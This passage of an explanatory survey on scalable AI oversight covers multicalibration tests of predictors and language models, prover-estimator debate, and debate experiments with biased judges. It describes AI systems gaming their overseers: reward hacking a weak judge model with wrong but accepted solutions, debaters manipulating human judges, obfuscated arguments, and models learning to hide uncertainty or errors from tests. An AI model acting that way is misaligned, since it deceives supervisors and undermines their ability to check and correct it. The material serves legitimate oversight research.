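This is the same idea as multiaccuracy, and Christiano and colleagues take the name from it. An estimate is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X to it can't reduce the expected squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, and its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁ because the error is correlated with c₁. Linear regression on a set of predictors always gives an estimate that is accurate with respect to all of them.

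The first case study is the expected product of n random numbers that follow a joint bell curve with averages of zero. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to pair the numbers. There are three ways to pair four numbers and 654,729,075 ways to pair twenty. A simple estimate adds up only some of these terms, chosen so that the sum is easy to compute. Combining two such estimates by regression requires counting the terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. They conjecture that no other efficient method of combining the estimates is exactly accurate either.

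They also give a sampling method that approximates the overlap. It works well when the estimates are sufficiently different, but can take exponentially long when they are nearly identical. They don't know of a method that avoids this problem.

The second case study is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole table, are 10.5, 12 and 12.5 for this table.

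Regression combines the three estimates accurately over random tables, but it sometimes gives an impossible negative answer for a table with no negative entries. This happens, for example, when the table has an odd number of rows, a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the whole table. This is never negative for a table with no negative entries, and in the small example it gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, very close to the truth. But it isn't accurate in the required sense, because that definition suits estimates combined by adding, not multiplying.

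Christiano and colleagues gave up on the objective version for these reasons and for one they consider more important. Accuracy depends on a distribution of expressions, and the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They want an estimate that follows from a given state of knowledge. They still think some formal version of the principle should exist, but they have none that satisfies them.

They are interested partly because heuristic estimates might reveal things about neural networks that testing can't. For instance, if a model does something harmful once in a million cases, it takes about a million samples to observe it once. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might not need those samples.

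However, the output of an estimator that used every argument it received would still depend on who chose the arguments. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a sum has many positive and negative terms, and an argument correctly calculates only the positive ones. They leave open whether the estimator should detect that someone has selected the evidence, or whether we need a separate way to judge the quality of arguments.

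## What happens when real predictors and language models are tested group by group?

Tests on real systems have found errors that overall calibration hides, including errors that cancel out within a single topic. How much the tests reveal depends on which groups the researchers choose and how much data they have.

### Confidence in answers to different kinds of question

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) multicalibrated a language model's confidence across kinds of question. They tried to correct errors that cancel out between subjects, such as overconfidence about academic citations and underconfidence about the capitals of US states.

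Testing a language model group by group first requires defining the groups, because the questions it answers don't come with recorded features such as age or sex. One method turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups questions with similar embeddings. Another asks a language model to label each question by answering yes or no to prompts such as whether it is ambiguous or requires high-school knowledge.

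To get a confidence score to correct, they showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked it to reply "True" or "False". The score was the probability the model gave to "True", divided by the sum of its probabilities for the two words.

Detommaso and colleagues tested four small models on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, the uncorrected scores had an average squared error of 0.305, worse than the 0.25 from a constant score of 50%. The original patching algorithm reduced the error to 0.252. Histogram binning reduced it further, to 0.230, although it ignores groups and replaces the scores in each bin with the share of right answers in that bin. The patching algorithm had overfitted. In small patches, it corrected apparent errors that were due to chance.

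They then revised the algorithm to correct larger patches, such as all the scores below 40% in a group, and to stop when the squared error on separate data no longer falls. This version reduced the error to 0.225. They also checked the scores by subject. On medical questions, the typical gap between score and accuracy (the root mean square) fell from 25 percentage points to 8. But a method that ignores groups and fits one smooth curve to all the scores did nearly as well on these questions, also reaching 8 points.

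### Are calibrated predictors already multicalibrated?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied how often the extra correction is worthwhile in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. Their conference poster lists about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets with 10 models, and the longer paper covers more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets. The data include surveys, bank and mortgage records, product reviews, online comments and images. For each dataset, they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as married people over 60 or comments containing the word "Muslim", each with more than 0.5% of the cases.

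The experiments compared ordinary training alone with ordinary training followed by either standard recalibration or multicalibration. A model with no correction could train on all the available data, while the others usually had to set some aside for the correction. The table shows some of the results, given as the calibration error in the worst group, in percentage points. This error is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

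| Predictor and task | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original patching algorithm | 2023 multicalibration method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Language model, toxic comments | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 8.1 |

Isotonic regression uses the pool adjacent violators method described earlier, which ignores groups.

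On survey and financial records, models that were calibrated overall were often already close to multicalibrated. Neither multicalibration method significantly improved the neural network in the first row. On the mortgage records, however, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 3 to 7 points. It also greatly improved poorly calibrated models, such as the simple classifier naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often did almost as well. Multicalibration was more useful for language and image models, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, though isotonic regression did best on the toxic comments.

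The correction can also reduce accuracy because it uses data that could have trained the model. On the mortgage records, the worst group's error was lowest when the researchers set aside 40% of the training data, but the neural network was then about two percentage points less accurate than when they set aside 10%.

Hansen and colleagues chose groups that a practitioner might want to protect. They point out that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. Their finding that many predictors were "already multicalibrated" therefore applies to short lists of groups defined by one or two features.

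Later studies have qualified the finding. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that some uncorrected models had low group errors, but that correction generally reduced them further. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) still cites evidence that ordinary calibration can beat a separate multicalibration step on some tasks. Researchers at Meta, who used far more data and groups, disagree with the finding most clearly.

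### Letting the algorithm find the groups

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect. Their algorithm, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds together the outputs of many small trees. Each tree sorts cases into leaves by their features, so one leaf might contain adults in the US. The current forecast is also a feature, so a leaf can contain adults in the US with forecasts between 60% and 70%. The original algorithm corrects forecasts for this same kind of group.

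1. Take the features, current forecasts and outcomes of the training cases.
2. Fit a series of trees that raise or lower the forecasts in their leaves to reduce the log loss, a penalty that is especially large for confident forecasts that turn out wrong.
3. Repeat with the new forecasts as a feature, because changing the forecasts can create errors in new places.
4. Stop when the loss on separate data no longer falls. If even the first round doesn't help, keep the original predictor.

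Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a simple logistic regression. They measured error using a method from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). For each group, the method finds the range of forecasts with the largest total gap between forecasts and outcomes, then divides this gap by the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The score is the largest result across all groups. It reflects the strength of the evidence for an error as well as the error's size, so a two-point gap in a group of a million people can count for more than a ten-point gap in a group of a hundred.

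On a very large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced this error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original patching algorithm. On the short lists of groups from Hansen and colleagues, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 36% for the patching algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression, even though only the patching algorithm had access to the lists.

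Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the earlier finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. On the two smallest datasets, with about 11,000 and 30,000 cases, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%. On a dataset with 3.2 million cases, it reduced the error by 93%. The survey and financial datasets that Hansen and colleagues used had between about 10,000 and 200,000 cases, which is often too few to reliably correct moderate errors in small groups.

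Meta now uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second. Researchers ran A/B tests on live traffic for 27 models already in use, comparing each with an MCGrad version. The existing models had been corrected by Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to all the forecasts. For 24 of the 27, the MCGrad version did significantly better and replaced the existing model.

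MCGrad also improved how well 24 of the models ranked positive cases above negative ones. Platt scaling can't do this, because it keeps forecasts in the same order. MCGrad can use features to separate cases that the original model gave similar forecasts. This makes the trials harder to interpret as evidence about multicalibration, because MCGrad's trees are in effect a second predictor trained on top of the first, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The A/B tests compared overall performance, not errors in particular groups.

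On another of Meta's platforms, MCGrad reduced the log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and the ECE for 86.0%. The researchers checked a sample of the models that got worse and found that most had a setup mistake, such as training and test data from clearly different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can make forecasts worse if the relationship between features and outcomes changes after training.

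Learned groups also have limits, because they depend on what the features capture. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the confidence of language models that judge which of two responses is better. Instead of a list of groups, it uses an internal representation of the responses, and its guarantee covers any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from that representation. Adding known groups by hand further reduces the errors on those groups.

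### One model in many languages

Calibration is easy to test by language, since a supervisor can usually tell which language a question is in. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in more than 100 languages for eight families of language models. It used human-translated multiple-choice questions and took a model's confidence to be the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

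In one test of 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where it was generally underconfident. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, had the smallest gap, with an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the others. Olmo3 was the only family with a higher ECE in English, and the difference was slight. In the larger test of 122 languages, LLaMA3's forecasts also tended to be worse in languages that are rarer on the web.

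A low ECE in one language doesn't mean the model is useful there. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 8.2% in Yoruba, better than its 13.9% in French. But it answered 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, and guessing among four options would get 25%. It was fairly well calibrated in Yoruba because its accuracy was close to chance and its confidence was suitably low.

Temperature scaling makes every prediction more or less confident by the same factor. With a single correction for all languages, it raised LLaMA3's average ECE from 22.4% to 23.4%. A method that uses the model's internal layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to an answer, worked much better. For most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave better-calibrated probabilities than the last one. Averaging the better layers, with the same selection for every language, reduced the ECE to 11.8%. Choosing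 the layers separately for each language reduced it to 6.0%, and adding a separate isotonic regression for each language reduced it to 3.1%.

The main experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The leading models are far more capable, so the figures may not apply to them. The correction for each language requires labeled questions in that language and access to the model's internals. A supervisor who sees only answers and confidence scores can find the errors but can't correct them by choosing layers.

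### Errors that cancel within a topic

Languages and topics describe what a user asked. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) also groups answers by how the model reasoned. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Fedorova and colleagues suspected that these steps could reveal errors that a topic average hides.

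They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks: MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The initial confidence scores came from the same "True" or "False" method that Detommaso and colleagues used. The researchers clustered the questions' embeddings into 27 to 42 topic groups per benchmark.

For the reasoning groups, the researchers wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, seriously considered at least two answers, corrected an earlier claim, or checked a step by another method. A second model, Gemma4-31B, answered them using only the reasoning, without access to the original question, the right answer or the confidence score. The researchers then ran the patching algorithm with the topic groups, with the reasoning groups, and with both.

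The central example comes from the computer-security questions in MMLU. After the algorithm corrected the scores by topic alone, answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But the reasoning behind some of these answers treated more than one option as plausible.

| Computer-security answers at 70–80% confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Average confidence |
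|---|---|---|---|
| Several plausible options in the reasoning | 17 of 34 | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| All others | 48 of 53 | 90.6% | 76.4% |
| Together | 65 of 87 | 74.7% | 76.1% |

The scores were about 26 points too high for the first set of answers and 14 points too low for the second, and these errors almost canceled in the average. Using each set's accuracy as the forecast for its answers would reduce the squared error from about 0.19 to 0.15.

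The sample is small. If the true rate in the first set had been 75.6%, 17 or fewer right answers out of 34 would come up only about once in 900 tries. However, the researchers could have looked at many combinations of 39 topics, ten reasoning questions and several confidence ranges, and a few of those would show striking splits by luck. The results on all the test questions are therefore stronger evidence. The average squared errors (Brier scores) below come from about 2,900 to 4,100 answers per benchmark, none of which were used to fit the corrections.

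| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction compared with topics alone | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

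Most of the improvement over the uncorrected scores comes from ordinary recalibration, as in the earlier studies. Topic groups reduce the error further, and adding the reasoning groups reduces it again on every benchmark. The wider test class therefore detected real errors that the topic tests had missed. The method also reduced the error when Fedorova and colleagues applied it to detecting unsafe responses.

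Correcting the scores based on reasoning alone also calibrated them better within topics than applying a single correction to all answers, although the algorithm never used the topics. The errors followed a similar pattern across six MMLU topics that the researchers examined. When the initial confidence was at least 90%, a single correction left the scores too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low for the others.

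Correcting by reasoning couldn't replace correcting by topic everywhere, since correcting by topic did better on PopQA. Even with both corrections, the worst PopQA topic had a typical error of about 31 points, though some of this may be due to chance because topics can be small.

The labels don't have to come from a strong model. Qwen3-4B is smaller than the model that produced the answers, but adding groups based on its labels of the reasoning to the topics still lowered the squared error on all four benchmarks. So did adding groups based on simple features of the text, such as its length and how often it contained words like "perhaps". The gains were usually smaller than with Gemma4-31B's labels.

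### When more groups don't help

Fedorova and colleagues show that adding groups can also make the final predictor worse. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and the predictor initially predicts rates of 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both and leaves the third at 20%. The average squared distance between the predictions and the true rates is then 0.053.

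The algorithm always makes the correction that reduces the squared error most. If we now add a group that contains all three kinds, that correction is to raise both kinds with a 20% forecast to their joint average of 80%. All three kinds then have a forecast of 80%. The remaining errors are within the loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops with an average squared distance of 0.24. Every step improved the predictor, but the extra group led the algorithm to merge kinds of answer that it would otherwise have kept apart. We should therefore measure the benefit of new groups on separate data, as the researchers did.

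They also applied each corrected predictor to the benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to. Using topics and reasoning gave a lower squared error than topics alone in all twelve transfers. But a predictor corrected on PopQA using both had a squared error of 0.269 on MMLU, worse than the 0.233 of the uncorrected scores. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 83% on MMLU. Correcting with labels from one set of questions can make predictions worse on another if the model's accuracy is very different there.

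### Models with no reason to evade the tests

The errors in the computer-security example cancel within a topic and a range of confidence. The earlier argument about chosen subsets depends on this kind of cancellation, which happened here by accident. Even a small model's unplanned errors can therefore pass a reasonable set of tests. But a simple additional question about the reasoning exposed these errors, so a weak supervisor could find the subset in this example.

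These experiments can't show how well the tests would work against a system trained to pass them, because the researchers corrected the scores of models that were already trained and hadn't been rewarded for hiding errors from the tests. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores as a training signal, so their method gives the model no incentive to change its reasoning. But they cite evidence that some kinds of training can encourage models to conceal information. If a developer rewarded a model for high confidence scores from such a predictor, the model might learn to leave signs of uncertainty out of its reasoning, and the groups that once revealed errors might no longer reveal them.

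Fedorova and colleagues suggest that new questions about the reasoning could still detect signs of imperfect concealment, such as unusually strong expressions of confidence, but their experiments don't test this. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply to questions like those in the labeled data, not to ones an adversary has written. To measure strategic error, researchers would have to reward a model for making errors that a known set of tests misses, then see whether a supervisor with different tests could find them.

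## Can the supervisor's tests be strengthened, for example by a second AI?

A supervisor can strengthen her tests by recording more about each case or by having a second AI look for errors that she couldn't find herself. Researchers have proved that the second approach works under certain conditions, and outcome indistinguishability (OI) is central to the proof.

### Recording more about each case

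Dwork and colleagues point out that records can identify every person and still leave out information that matters for the prediction. Apart from identical twins, everyone has a unique genome, but it doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. A predictor might pass every efficient test on the existing records even though one more fact, perhaps easy to collect, would expose its errors.

They propose adding such facts over time. The supervisor records something new about each case, collects fresh outcomes, and adds tests that use the new information. She then corrects the existing predictor wherever it fails a test, instead of starting again. The questions about a model's reasoning in the previous section are an example of this enrichment.

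Only a limited number of the supervisor's additions can reveal a large error. In the correction algorithm for OI, every correction lowers the expected squared error, so a predictor that starts by giving everyone 50% needs at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε = 0.1. Recording a new fact changes neither the forecasts nor the outcomes, so it doesn't raise the squared error. The same bound therefore applies to the total number of corrections, however many facts the supervisor adds.

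This bound limits how often she can succeed, but she might still record a thousand useless facts before she finds one that matters. Suppose she could record any of 50 facts, and the errors depend on whether two particular ones agree. Recording either one alone may reveal nothing, and there are 1,225 pairs to try. In the earlier cipher example, the records already contain all the relevant facts, but she can't find the failing test without the key.

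Small hidden sets are also a problem. If the forecasts are 50 percentage points too high on 1% of cases, a test for that set has an advantage of only 0.005. With the tolerance set that low, the bound allows more than 13,000 corrections. The bound also assumes that the predictor changes only when the supervisor corrects it. A system that moved its errors elsewhere after each new test could raise the squared error again, and the process might never end.

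### Debates that hide the flaw

The supervisor's main difficulty is knowing where to look, and another AI might be better at that. As an earlier section showed, query access lets a weak tester check hard answers when she knows how to break the task into easier parts. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which the AIs themselves break the task down. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. In the recursive version, they narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. A dispute about a large change to a program might end with a claim about which version of a library the company uses.

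*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard ones, so that its opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't say where.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two different large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no fast way to find its factors is publicly known. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and an opponent that guesses which one to dispute has a one in ten chance of being right. The dishonest debater can then divide the chosen range into ten again, so after three rounds of guessing, the chance that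 the opponent has chosen the false claim every time is one in a thousand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that arguments like this emerged naturally in earlier experiments. One earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form humans could check, which is less efficient than checking only a small part.

### Rewarding the prover for finding errors

In prover-estimator debate, the AI that attacks the argument no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them. A debate has these steps:

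1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A trusted random draw selects one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
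4. If the prover named a direction, its reward is the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability. The reward is positive if the difference is in the direction it named and negative otherwise. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the next round starts with the estimator's probability for it. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

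Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply only 40%. A prover that said 70% was too high gains 0.3 on average, and one that said it was too low loses 0.3. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can win without finding the factor. It knows that exactly one subclaim is false, so it gives the original claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. The prover doesn't know which subclaim is false either. If it picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. With q subclaims, its average gain is

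(1 − 1/q) · (1/q) − (1/q) · (1 − 1/q) = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. For a true subclaim, the estimator's probability is off by only 1/q. If the prover splits that subclaim into q equally obscure parts, the error falls to at most 1/q².

### The prover supplies the tests

The prover can make a profit only if it can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Let p̂ be the estimator's probability for the subclaim that the prover picks, and let z be 1 if that subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Let a be 1 if the prover says "too low" and −1 if it says "too high". If we could compare the estimate with the truth directly, the prover would gain

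a · (z − p̂).

If we instead drew z from the estimator's own probabilities, the prover's gain would average zero no matter how the prover chose. Its average gain on real answers is therefore the difference between its average results on real and simulated answers, which is the advantage of a distinguisher. If the estimator satisfies OI with tolerance δ for distinguishers of this kind, the prover can't gain more than δ on average.

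In the actual debate, the true answer isn't available, so the reward depends on the estimator's probabilities in the next round. Those probabilities are also nearly indistinguishable from the truth, so the prover's average gain in each round is still at most about 2δ.

In the earlier sections, the test class contained the checks that a human supervisor could run. Here it contains simple calculations that can query the prover several times, so the errors it can detect depend on what the prover can recognize, rather than what the human can. Suppose the estimator's probabilities are too high on some subset T that no human could recognize. If the prover can recognize T, it can gain by choosing subclaims from T and saying "too high". This gives the supervisor a way to detect errors that, as argued earlier, a stronger system could hide on sets she can't identify. It doesn't help with sets that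 the prover can't identify either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a method much like the correction algorithm for OI to prove that a suitable estimator exists. After at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments, the prover can no longer distinguish the estimates from the truth. But nobody can run this procedure in practice, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that an estimator of limited size exists, so training would have to find it some other way.

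### Arguments that survive small mistakes

The protocol must also protect an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. Suppose a true claim rests on ten true steps. The estimator could give the claim a probability of 0% and each step 90%, as it did for the ten ranges. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so an honest prover gains nothing from comparing them. The estimator is off by 100 points on the claim but by only 10 on each step, and another split could reduce the error to one point.

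Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how quickly errors can shrink. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if

Pr[conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ · ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This has to hold for every ε and however the mistakes are related. If the estimator is off by some amount on a claim, it must then be off by at least 1/ρ of that amount on some subclaim. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes up for the smaller errors.

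In their example, the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. With 12 studies, eight are favorable, and the majority disappears only if at least two of those eight are flawed. If each study has at most a probability ε of being flawed, the expected number of flawed studies among the eight is at most 8ε. The probability that two or more are flawed is therefore at most 8ε/2 = 4ε, so ρ = 4. With a 5% chance of a flaw in each study, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. For a chain of 12 steps that must all be right, ρ is 12, and a 5% chance of a mistake in each step gives a bound of 60%.

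The original 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. The July 2026 revision uses the definition above, which is based on each subclaim's marginal probability of being wrong, meaning the probability when it is considered by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

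### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Let V be the prover's total reward, and d the number of times the prover can split a claim before a human judges.

Completeness says that honesty pays. If the prover can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim, and its way of splitting them is ρ-stable, then it has a strategy that earns on average

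E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. If the prover can answer correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and its arguments are stable on all but another fraction γ, the result holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions.

Soundness says that dishonesty doesn't pay. For any prover, there is an estimator against which the prover's average reward is

E[V] ≤ Pr[prover's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

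where η is a tolerance that we can choose. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable and neither side can answer the subclaims. The estimator is a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits and each operation may be a query to the prover.

The estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only if q is small, because 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An argument from the majority of many studies is stable, but considering 12 studies in one step makes q · 2^(3q) more than 800 billion. Splitting claims into pairs keeps this factor small but requires more rounds, which makes the rewards harder to tell apart. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/2,048, or about 0.00049, while one that is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.00044 + η. To separate the two, η must be below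 0.00005, and at η = 0.00001, 1/η² is 10 billion.

A second theorem applies if training succeeds in reaching an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds almost as well as possible. Under the same conditions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. To guarantee 95% accuracy, ε must be 0.01. In the example with ρ = 2 and d = 10, the prover must then be able to answer every subclaim on all but about five questions in a million, and its arguments must be stable equally often.

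Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the supervisor check whether training has worked by measuring the prover's average reward. This should fall below a known threshold if the prover can't produce stable arguments with subclaims that it can answer. A high reward is good evidence only if the estimator is also well trained, since a prover can get an equally high reward by exploiting a weak estimator's mistakes.

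### Where the guarantee stops

The soundness guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, so it has the same weakness for small groups as the earlier tests. A prover that gives wrong answers to one question in a thousand lowers the main term in its reward bound by only 0.1%. If η is larger than that loss, the theorem doesn't imply that those answers reduce the prover's reward. If someone later selects questions of that kind, the average over the old questions is little evidence of how accurate the prover will be on the new ones.

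The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a prover knows that a claim is true but can support it only with an unstable argument, the estimator can defeat the argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, since one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and leave less precise claims to the debate.

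The need for stability extends beyond this one protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a quantity called fractional block sensitivity exactly determines which problems recursive debates of this type can solve efficiently, as long as the debate can use human judgment only by asking questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their ρ measures the same quantity. In the original form of recursive debate, the second debater must identify which subproblems the first debater got wrong. This may take far more computation than creating the subproblems, which is a serious obstacle for real AI systems with limited computing power. The newer paper's protocol requires the second debater to find subproblems that strongly affect the result, but not to know which ones the first debater got wrong.

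The last round of a debate relies on human judgment. The theorems treat the human as an oracle and define the correct answer as the one that a complete argument would support if humans judged every basic step. If humans are systematically wrong about those steps, a debate that works perfectly will reach the wrong answer. To show this, Irving imagines people checking every branch of the argument instead of holding a debate. If their biases would make even that check go wrong, a faster way of doing it has the same problem, although some protocols might resist certain kinds of systematic error.

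The theorem about equilibria doesn't show that training will reach one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behavior.

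### Debate in front of biased judges

Recent experiments have tested how well debate works when judges are biased. The debates were simpler, with no probabilities for subclaims, and the judge read the whole exchange. The results are therefore evidence about the judgments a debate relies on, but not about whether prover-estimator debate works.

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied judges with mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which made related false statements more plausible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

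The experiments included 507 people. In the basic debate, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the statements, and accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but judges who guessed would get 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

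In the pooled debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of people's judgments were right after the debate. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right more often, 75% of the time. But if we read the confidence scores as percentages, the people who made these judgments were still overconfident.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still usually wrong after the debate. Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how closely a model follows role-play instructions. The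 debaters were also only modestly stronger than some of the AI judges, so the results may not apply to much weaker judges.

Adding judges helped people more than AIs. When groups of people voted and the researchers weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 weren't significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies discussed a case, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned personas. Extra judges are of little use if they share the same mistakes, as with the reviewers in an earlier section.

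An earlier study of biased judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have strong opinions. Carro and colleagues note that debate helped people less in that study than in their own, although people in the earlier study started with higher accuracy.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit a particular bias, which the debaters in the experiments above weren't doing. They had AIs debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, relying on first impressions, extra length, technical jargon or logical fallacies. That side argued for the real culprit in half of these debates and for an innocent suspect in the other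 half.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single style of manipulation. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which manipulation changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in favor of the side that used it and changed none against that side, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a typical manipulative argument. But training debaters to win would also select for arguments that work on a judge.

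In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. They measured accuracy against the correct answers, which the judge never saw. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

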